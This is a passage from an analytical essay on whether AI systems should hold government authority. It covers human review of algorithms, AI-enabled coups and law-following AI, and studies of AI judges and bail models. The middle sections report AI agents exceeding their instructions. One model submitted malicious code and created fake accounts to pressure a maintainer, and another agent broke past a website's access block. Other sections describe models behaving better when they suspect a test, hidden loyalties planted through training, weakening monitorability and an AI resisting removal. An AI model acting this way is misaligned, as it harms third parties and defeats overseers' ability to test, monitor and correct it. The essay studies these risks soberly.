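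The Wisconsin Supreme Court took nearly the opposite approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they kept their discretion and saw a written list of the tool's weaknesses. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to show it to judges otherwise.

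The Wisconsin court asked whether the judge was free to disagree, while the European court asked how much the score determined the decision in practice. The European question is much closer to what matters for the boundary, because officials who are free to disagree may never do so. But it is hard to answer from outside. If officials follow a system's recommendation in 98% of cases, they may be signing without reading, or they may be checking every file and rarely finding a mistake.

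Even the European test would have missed most of the Dutch scandal. When the Dutch regulator first visited the benefits office in April 2019, it was looking for possible breaches of Article 22, among other things, but the violations it reported were of the rules on lawful and fair use of personal data. Officials had reviewed the files the model selected, so it would have been hard to argue that no human was involved.

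### When a human decision is more than a signature

Reviewers need more than the formal power to say no, time and a copy of the file. The evidence above suggests that the order of work also matters. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to look for support for it, as the Dutch reviewers may have done, so she should reach her own view before she sees the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the known remedies.

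The same list recommends that reviewers give a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Agencies often require reasons only for overrules, which makes agreeing easier. The list also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. An agency could go further and add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue. If reviewers who agree 98% of the time also catch most of the planted mistakes, they are reading the files.

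*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that someone can be responsible only if the system's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. The Dutch reviewers would have failed this test because they didn't know why the model had picked a family. Agencies can meet it more easily when the system produces claims that a person can check. A reviewer can check "The file contains no doctor's letter" by opening the file, but has nothing to look up for "This applicant resembles people who committed fraud."

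Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month, a proper human review of each takes 20 minutes, and its five officials have 700 working hours a month between them. Reviewing every claim properly would take 3,333 hours, or about 24 officials. With five, each claim gets just over four minutes, so the agency has in effect given the AI the authority to decide, no matter who signs the letters.

It could save time by reviewing only the claims that the AI would refuse. If there are 2,000 of those, reviewing them takes 667 hours, which the five officials can just manage. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for distributing humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule, under which the software may queue cases for review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects applicants from the worst mistakes, but it doesn't fully satisfy the boundary, because an AI that approves claims by its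 own judgment is still deciding who gets public money. The Dutch model also followed this rule, apart from the delays it caused, so what happens to people in the queue matters as much as who put them there.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents now perform so many official acts that no accountable official can review each one. Unless an agency slows its agents down or confines them to tasks where people have settled the answer in advance, adding a signature to each act won't make anybody accountable for it.

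Careful review of single cases would not have prevented Robodebt either, because a clerk following instructions would have checked the division by 26 and found it correct. Only people with the power to change a formula can answer for it, so they have to sign off on it before the system starts. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it publish its reasons and evidence that its reviewers can catch the algorithm's mistakes, then wait for democratic approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges American states to ask whether to use AI at all before asking how. Under either procedure, Australian ministers would have had to defend income averaging in public before the first letter went out.

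## The argument from concentrated and irreversible power

Publishing a formula before using it restrains ministers who fear public opinion, but not a leader who intends to hold power illegally. Such a leader has always needed many people to carry out orders, some of whom refuse. If AI systems replaced officials, police and soldiers, the leader would no longer need their cooperation. The argument from concentrated power also concerns the AI itself, which might misuse an office without anyone telling it to. Both dangers are worse if people can't take the power back afterwards.

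### Refusal as a check on rulers

On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied the government quarter of Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The elected ministers fled. Trade unions called a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his authority. Kapp had enough soldiers to hold the ministries but too few people willing to work in them, and he gave up after four days.

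Refusal had also helped the rebels, because army commanders declined to fire on them and the ministers fled only after that. If soldiers had always obeyed the lawful government, they might have ended the coup on its first morning.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, count a government's dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny. Whitehead and Whitehead (2026), in *AI Authoritarianism*, call officials who can refuse orders "the brakes". O'Keefe and colleagues also include workers outside government, whose resistance can make a coup less rewarding. Keeping AI out of government but allowing it in the economy wouldn't protect that part of the safeguard. The general strike against the Kapp Putsch in 1920 would have had little effect if AI had been running Germany's trains and power stations.

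People ordered to commit atrocities often do not refuse. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men. In July 1942 its commander ordered them to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at first. The battalion killed at least 1,500 people that day.

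So human police do little to protect a minority that an established government has decided to attack, and replacing them with machines might not make that minority much less safe. Refusal seems to work better when it is unclear who the government is, as in 1920. A coup is also easier to stop than a massacre. The shooting at Józefów went ahead despite a dozen refusals, whereas the planners of a coup need secrecy, so a single warning can stop them.

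Suppose 200 officers must know about a coup in advance, and each has about a 2.4% chance of warning parliament, the same as the chance that one of those policemen stepped forward. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.976²⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Real plotters have better odds, because they choose people they trust and those people influence one another.

A plotter with AI soldiers would have much better odds still. Two hundred copies of one model will mostly respond to the same order in the same way, so the plan depends on one response instead of 200. The plotter can also try different wordings on a private copy until it obeys. Nobody can test a colonel this way, because a colonel who refuses will remember being asked. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI agent's memory may be erasable, and that it wouldn't betray its boss for a lighter sentence.

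### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to seize power with advanced AI. They think a very small group, or even one person, could do it in an established democracy.

The most open way to concentrate power with AI is to replace people with systems loyal to a single leader. A president could bring AI into the army and police for respectable reasons, such as saving soldiers' lives, and have every system take its orders from the president's office. If the president later gave an illegal order, the chain of command would no longer include anyone who might refuse it.

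With hidden loyalties, the leader could seize power without holding office. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. Military robots running on the model would pass the army's security tests and later join a coup that the army knew nothing about. If the company also used its models to build their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next.

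Plotters could also rely on exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. A few people in a company or government would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, while their opponents had nothing comparable. Developers can also restrict access for good reasons, as Anthropic may have done when it limited its most capable model to selected partners.

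A ban on AI office-holders would do little to prevent this concentration of power. It would stop a president from making an AI system a general or a police chief. But it wouldn't cover a perfectly obedient robot soldier, which acts on its commander's reasons rather than its own, even though that obedience is what makes it useful in a coup. It also wouldn't cover exclusive access, because a company that keeps its best model to itself is making economic use of AI.

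The ban would still keep people in some posts where their refusal would matter. The leader would need a human prosecutor to bring false charges, a human judge to convict, and human election officials to change the result. These people could refuse to make the coup look lawful, though they couldn't stop the robots.

Supporters of the boundary who worry about coups therefore need further rules. A country could require officers under separate commands to approve any use of armed machines inside its borders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the strongest systems among several independent parties, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. A country could adopt all of these measures whether or not it allowed AI officials.

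### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties. They call an agent without this constraint an *AI henchman*. It serves the person it works for and breaks the law whenever doing so would benefit that person on balance. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president facing a difficult election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Henchmen would carry out the order if they expected her to get away with it, but law-following agents would refuse.

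If the training worked, such agents could be much more reliable than people. They have no families to threaten and no comrades to disappoint. Their uniformity, which is dangerous when they obey, would protect the public because all 200 copies would refuse. This is a strong objection to the first strand, which shows that obedient AI is dangerous but not that people like those who shot the villagers of Józefów are a better safeguard than machines that would refuse.

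O'Keefe and colleagues would disqualify any AI agent that is not demonstrably law-following from some government roles. They take no firm position on when governments should ban AI agents altogether, but they give three reasons to doubt such a ban. It would make government less efficient, it might leave regulators unable to supervise private AI systems that people can't evaluate unaided, and competition from other countries might force a government to abandon it. These are mostly objections to keeping AI out of government work, and the boundary doesn't require that. A regulator could still use AI to inspect other AI systems, provided that a person decided what to do about the findings, although this may be too slow if the regulator has only seconds to act.

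Their prison example is closer to the boundary. A warden forges a doctor's note so that a prisoner goes without medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But the prisoner can't sue an AI warden, because it is not a legal person, and can't sue the state either if the state has strong legal immunity. The boundary would give the prisoner someone to sue by requiring a human warden. A statute that let prisoners sue the state would do so too, which suggests that American immunity law is part of the problem.

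Law-following AI also depends on the law being good. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. Police had already arrested many communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. An AI police force that accepted the Act would have obeyed many of the orders that followed. One that rejected the Act would have been deciding who governed Germany, and if every officer ran on the same model, nobody could have overruled that decision.

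*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. It adds that some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

A model with enough power to stop a coup might also have enough to carry one out, so people would have to be sure they could trust it before giving it that power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before entrusting agents with government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

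### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Two incidents in 2026 show that developers were far from being able to verify this. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

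In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other developers, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

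The other incident directly involved a government. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into the system behind a public website that held statistics on Australian health spending. In Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was worried that the agent did this when "It wasn't asked to." The site had blocked the agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block. It reached no personal data. But Australian security agencies failed to detect the breach, and OpenAI did not report it until 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address.

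In both incidents, an agent with an ordinary task ignored a limit on how to do it, and the first did so under test conditions that made misconduct easier. Neither incident suggests that the agent wanted political power. They are better evidence about fitness for office, because an official's authority is defined largely by its limits. A tax inspector who breaks into a house to finish an audit is unfit for the job, even if she only wants to collect the right amount.

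### Models that suspect a test

A developer could keep correcting and retesting a model until it stopped doing such things, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网. A model can consider this without believing it, and might behave normally even if it does believe it. But in a separate study, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

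Two posts on the forum LessWrong look at whether this suspicion affects what models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a measure Anthropic takes from inside the model. Treating the situation as a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated behavioural audits, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the choices got better or worse.

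peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct experiment on a related model, using a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison used only one task, but the drop is in the direction that would make tests flatter a model.

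A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a certain model would abuse government power. They give it a test that a trustworthy model passes 95% of the time. An untrustworthy model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is untrustworthy falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%.

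If the untrustworthy model always recognises the test and behaves well, it also passes 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 10%, so people learn nothing from the test.

Human candidates also behave better when voters are watching, but a government might install the same model in every ministry, so its faults could affect more of the government than those of one bad minister.

Governments could monitor an AI after giving it power instead of relying on tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a second AI reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *The Law-Following AI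 Framework* (2025) gives similar reasons to doubt that developers can make an AI's obedience to the law last. Until someone gives them power, a model that obeys the law only when observed may look the same as one that always obeys it.

All this evidence is about the AI of 2026. If researchers found a reliable way to verify what a model would do in office, the second strand would be much weaker. It therefore supports keeping AI out of office until such a method exists, but not banning it from office *however well it would perform*.

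### Whether people could take power back

A prime minister can dismiss an incompetent minister in an afternoon, but an AI minister may become too difficult to dismiss, as in the example of the elected finance minister. That difficulty affects how much risk is worth taking when first appointing one.

Suppose an AI government is worth 1 unit a year more than a human one while it behaves well, and 20 units a year less once it goes bad. Each year it has a 1% chance of going bad, whether or not people can replace it. If they can always replace it at the end of a bad year, its expected advantage is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 units a year, so they should accept it. If they can never replace it, the chance that it has already gone bad reaches 4.9% in the fifth year. From then on its expected advantage is negative, and in the fiftieth year it is about −7.3 units.

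The 1% is invented, and someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million won't be persuaded by the example. The example also leaves out the chance that a human government becomes a tyranny, and including it would make the AI look better by comparison. But human tyrants grow old and die, and their successors sometimes quarrel, while an AI could keep running for as long as somebody, or the AI itself, maintained the computers.

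The difficulty of restoring human government depends on how many experienced staff remain. Suppose a tax agency with 10,000 staff stops hiring, and 8% of those remaining leave each year. After 20 years, it has about 1,900. If each experienced person can train two recruits in three years, the agency can return to full strength in about six years. After 35 years, it has only about 540 and needs about nine years. Once they have all left, only the AI can do the job, and no experienced staff remain to train recruits.

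An AI that was merely bad at collecting taxes might keep collecting them while it trained its replacements. An AI that resisted removal would not help in this way, and neither would one controlled by a leader who wanted to stay in power. The state would then have to fight for control of a system it depended on for revenue. Recovery is therefore likely to be hardest in these cases, which are also the ones where people most need it.

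Supporters of the boundary can fairly claim that keeping people in office makes this less likely. But a ban on AI office-holders isn't enough to preserve officials' skills, because they could still use AI for advice. An official may properly hold decision authority at first but, after ten years of approving good AI drafts, forget how to write a draft or recognise a bad one. So officials would have to keep practising these skills. A ministry could test them by switching off its AI for a week every year and seeing whether staff could still pay pensions. If they couldn't, the minister would be unable to stop using the AI safely, despite having the legal power to stop.

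## The case for letting AI decide

Keeping officials able to work without AI costs money, but opponents of the boundary think the greater harm is to the people those officials judge. If an AI would decide asylum and bail cases better than people do, every year of a ban leaves some people in danger or in jail for no good reason. Good results may not give anyone a right to rule, but that principle doesn't help someone deported by a careless judge.

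### Asylum and the luck of the draw

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examined American asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Courts mostly assign these cases without looking at their merits, so judges in the same building should see similar mixes of strong and weak claims from any one country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges did.

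These figures imply many wrong decisions, regardless of which applicants deserved asylum. If the two Miami judges had heard the same 100 Colombians, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. Assuming that each claim had a right answer, one judge would have been wrong in every disagreement, so at least 83 of their 200 decisions would have been wrong. Most pairs of judges would disagree less often, but applicants can't choose their judge, and someone wrongly refused asylum can be sent home and killed.

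Human judges can also be slow or corrupt. By 2025, the American immigration courts had a backlog of more than three million cases. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two judges took about $2.8 million from the builder and the co-owner of private youth detention centres, and the state's supreme court later threw out about 4,000 juvenile convictions. An AI doesn't gain anything from a bribe, though people can tamper with it. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* cited research showing that someone could plant a false idea in a language model by buying expired web domains for as little as $60 and filling them with misleading material.

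Suppose a country decides 100,000 asylum claims a year. Its officials get 15% of them wrong and an AI would get 5% wrong, with the mistakes split evenly between wrongful grants and wrongful refusals. A ban on AI then causes 5,000 extra wrongful refusals a year. If one in a hundred of those people is killed after being sent home, 50 more people die each year because of the ban. The numbers are invented, but supporters of a permanent ban have to accept some harm like this, because their rule applies however well an AI would perform.

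### Why judging is harder to score than driving

Many people already accept this reasoning about cars. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same areas (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. If a city banned such cars on the principle that a human should always be at the wheel, more people would be hurt, and few voters would think the principle was worth the injuries.

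But a driverless car's mistakes are easier to count than a court's. Everyone can recognise a crash, and almost nobody wants one, while a court that refuses asylum rarely learns what happened to the applicant. Judges also often have to decide what their decision should achieve, whereas a passenger tells the car where to go. And a court's ruling can change the law for later cases, but nothing a car does changes what counts as a crash. Consent is less of a difference than it first seems, because pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars either.

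Bail decisions are more like driving than asylum decisions are, because the judge mostly has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model used decision trees, a much older technique than today's language models, and its only inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and record. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

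The main difficulty was that nobody could know what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges also see things that are missing from the file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom, so jailed defendants may have been riskier than released ones whose files looked the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those fail to appear. Strict judges release 80 of a similar 100, and 15 fail to appear. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90 and count the ten the model rates riskiest as jailed. If seven of those ten failed to appear, 11 failures remain among the other 80, four fewer than under the strict judges. The researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the lenient judges released all 90. The method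 works only if both kinds of judge see similar defendants.

In a wider simulation, which had to estimate some missing outcomes, the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. It could also have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The second figure suggests that human discretion puts many people in jail unnecessarily, which should concern anyone who cares about liberty.

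Still, this was a simulation, and judges may have been pursuing aims that the model didn't include, such as letting a single parent go home. The model also only ranked defendants, so somebody had to choose between fewer missed court dates and fewer people in jail, a choice that can't be derived from the data.

### Language models as judges

Besides making predictions, most judges have to read the law and apply it to a dispute, which computers did badly until recently. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on this in *Judge AI*. They gave it an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the case, a general had been convicted of helping an army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The general was remorseful in some versions and mocked the tribunal in others. The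 versions also varied in whether an earlier ruling by the same court supported upholding the conviction or overturning it.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times with GPT-4o. When the general was remorseful and the earlier ruling supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Overall, his character swayed the judges but not GPT-4o. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision, which GPT-4o never did.

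GPT-4o did not always follow precedent, though. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the earlier ruling favored upholding it, and in about three-quarters of runs when the ruling favored reversing it. Posner and Saran also told it that real judges feel sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but it treated the remorseful general no better.

Because war crimes appeals are unusual, the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. A woman has suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so the judge must choose which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the crash happened. A court in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case,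 which the original experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived.

In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The older GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the parties' home state every time, even in Wyoming, which shows that an AI can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong in half its cases.

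The judges departed from the law in a pattern. This table shows how often they followed the law, averaged across the versions where the plaintiff was more sympathetic and those where the defendant was.

| | Law gave full damages | Law capped damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's fixed rule | 88% | 67% |
| South Dakota's flexible standard | 65% | 26% |

Each figure comes from only about 15 judges. But the judges departed from the law most often when it was flexible and following it would have cost a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, they followed the law about 77% of the time, so GPT-5's lead was much smaller where the right answer was clearest.

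Posner and Saran doubt that all the South Dakota answers were errors, because the standard lets a judge consider where the injury happened as well as where people lived. They also mention that in 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap for violating the right to a jury trial. A judge who strained to avoid the cap in 2018 gave the wrong answer in the experiment but reached the result that the state's highest court soon required.

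### What counts as judging well

Claude Fable 5 led on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56% on 1 October 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench*. The tasks measure skills that a judge needs, such as reading a contract clause, but they don't involve deciding a whole case in which both parties have a point.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a sentencing experiment in which every language model tested came closer to the human judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper treats this as evidence that the models were more accurate, though it accepts that nobody knows the correct sentence.

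Whether that is right depends on why judges make mistakes. Suppose all judges share a bias of *b* years, and their sentences also vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of *s* years. Their average squared error is *b*² + *s*². A model that always gives the average sentence removes *s*² but keeps *b*². If the shared bias is one year and the random variation is two, the error falls from 5 to 1. If the bias is three years and the variation is one, it falls only from 10 to 9. So a model that imitates the average judge would help a lot in a court like Miami's, but would do little for a group that nearly every judge treats too harshly.

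Courts also ask what a "reasonable person" would have done. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that Duke University researchers found chatbots matched human judgments of reasonableness well in some areas but showed worrying trends. The standard here is agreement with ordinary people, so a model would score higher for sharing their prejudices.

None of these tests has an answer key for cases where following the law would be unjust. In 1882, Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather in New York to secure his inheritance. The will was valid, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), most judges refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own crime. Two dissented because the statute was clear. A test that rewarded models for following the statute would have marked the majority's ruling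 wrong.

An AI might still have reached the majority's result, since the principle the majority relied on was itself part of the law. A better argument for the boundary is that making an exception to a statute is a use of power that people may want to keep for themselves. The scholars Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds of case that force judges to make such choices, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). New technology may create a situation lawmakers never imagined, a standard may be too vague to settle who is liable even when the facts are clear, or the judge may have to weigh values that have no common measure.

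Posner himself is sceptical about AI judges. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he says GPT followed the law much as law students did in the war crimes experiment, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. When a case could go either way, he wants a human to decide it "so we can argue about it". He also objects that the reasons an AI gives may not be the real basis for its decision. But his own experiment raises the same doubt about people, since the general's character influenced the judges and none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

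His preference makes most sense for the few cases that change the law. It is harder to defend for the Colombian in Miami, who gains nothing from being able to argue a case that luck has already decided.

### Agencies, politics and scrutiny

Much of the hope for AI in government is that it will replace slow and quarrelsome bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that AI can't free government agencies from politics. Bureaucracies are frustrating partly because people want conflicting things from them that can't be measured on one scale. A benefits office that checks every claim carefully will keep honest people waiting, and better software wouldn't resolve disagreements over how much waiting is fair.

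Farrell and Shalizi add that any system dealing with millions of people has to simplify them, and that each way of doing so helps some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi think citizens may find it just as hard to describe how an AI's categories affect them, so adding AI to an agency could increase political conflict.

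The point about conflicting goals would hold even for a superintelligent AI, because the conflict is between things people want. That is a good reason not to let AI set an agency's aims, but a weaker reason to keep it from deciding individual claims once parliament has set those aims, since human officials also have to simplify people's circumstances. A parliament could decide how many days of delay it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, and an AI could then apply that decision more faithfully than a thousand clerks. But the AI would have to make new trade-offs whenever a claim raised something parliament hadn't considered.

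AI might also make agencies easier to control. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a trap that American government has been in since 1887. Agencies need expertise to regulate complicated industries, but that expertise makes their work hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. Lawmakers and judges responded by demanding more procedure, which eventually became hard to follow too. To change a single number in an air pollution standard, one agency recently took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

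Caputo thinks AI could get government out of this trap by making government easier to understand. A member of Congress could use AI to search the record of a decision for the assumptions that mattered most. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions and performance. If an update changed the system so much that it amounted to amending a rule, the agency would have to go through new procedures. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, instead of to expertise in general.

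The second rule addresses a serious problem. If an updated model starts rejecting late applications that the old one would have accepted, the agency's policy has changed without a vote or an announcement. But most of what Caputo wants is compatible with the boundary, because AI can help people examine a decision without making it. His argument shows that excluding AI from government altogether would be a mistake, which the boundary's supporters already accept. It also depends on overseers having a model they can trust. If Congress and the agency use the same one, both may miss the same mistakes.

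### What people say they would accept

Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate being judged by a machine that they could not influence through appointments. Survey results are less clear, partly because small differences in wording matter. In 2019, researchers at IE University in Madrid asked people in eight European countries whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. About 25% did. In 2021, the university asked people about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. Of the Europeans surveyed, 51% were in favour, although 69% of British respondents were against.

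The 2021 question combined having fewer politicians with having an AI, so some people may have been in favour only because they disliked their politicians. The two surveys also covered different countries, and both came before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used a capable AI.

For an experiment in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of fictional legal proceedings decided by either a human or an AI judge. People thought human judges were fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. So part of the objection seems to be about how an AI judge would treat people, which its designers could change. Public opinion is therefore weak support for a permanent ban, and it could move further as people get used to AI.

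### How much advice could achieve

Society would lose much less by keeping AI out of government power if officials could get most of these benefits by taking advice from AI. Many already do. In surveys that Posner cites, a majority of federal judges report using AI in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which a language model helps write the judgment and a human judge controls it and remains responsible for it.

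AI advice can save a lot of time. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which AI tools raised law students' productivity by roughly 30% to more than 100%. Suppose a court receives 100,000 cases a year, decides 80,000, and has a backlog of 300,000. If AI makes its judges 30% more productive, they decide 104,000 cases a year and clear the backlog in 75 years. If it makes them twice as productive, they decide 160,000 and clear it in five. If the gain is only 30%, a ban on AI judges could leave people waiting for decades unless the government also hired more human judges.

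An AI that only advises could also provide most of the gain in accuracy. Suppose an official working alone gets 20% of claims wrong and an AI gets 5% wrong, including 2% that both get wrong. They disagree about 21% of claims, with the AI right about 18% and the official right about 3%. If the official gives way in 80% of these disagreements, chosen at random, her error rate falls to 8%, which is four-fifths of the improvement from letting the AI decide every claim. If she can tell which disagreements the AI has wrong, her error rate falls to 2%, lower than the AI's. But automation bias makes this difficult, and she may do no better than chance.

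Making decisions consistent is harder when officials stay in charge. Suppose the two Miami judges receive the same advice on each claim. If both follow it in half of their cases and otherwise decide as before, the gap between their grant rates falls from 83 points to about 42. To bring the gap below 10 points, both would have to follow the advice in at least 88% of cases, and an applicant could then reasonably doubt that the judges were still making the decisions.

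A legislature could reduce this problem by replacing some discretion with fixed rules, such as granting asylum to everyone who proves membership of a particular persecuted group. Software could then check the proof without exercising any authority, though a strict rule would exclude people in danger whom it didn't cover. Courts could also have AI compare judges' grant rates on similar claims and send refusals by outlying judges to a second human judge. That would have given Colombians in Miami some protection from the judge who refused 95% of them, without letting a machine decide who could stay.

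## Why a fixed rule and not case-by-case judgment

Someone who shares all the worries about AI in power may still doubt that a ban is the answer, because the threat depends on the use. It ranges from very small, when an AI decides who gets a parking permit, to very large, when an AI commands the police. It therefore seems sensible to assess each proposed use, approve the safe ones and refuse the rest.

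### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call this a choice between a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because each person has to work out what they require. Rules therefore suit questions that come up often. If hundreds of agencies each want AI for dozens of jobs, a single rule from parliament would save officials from having to decide thousands of separate cases.

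The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong answer. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes even a guide dog. If the waiter may admit any dog that seems well behaved, he is judging each case rather than following a rule.

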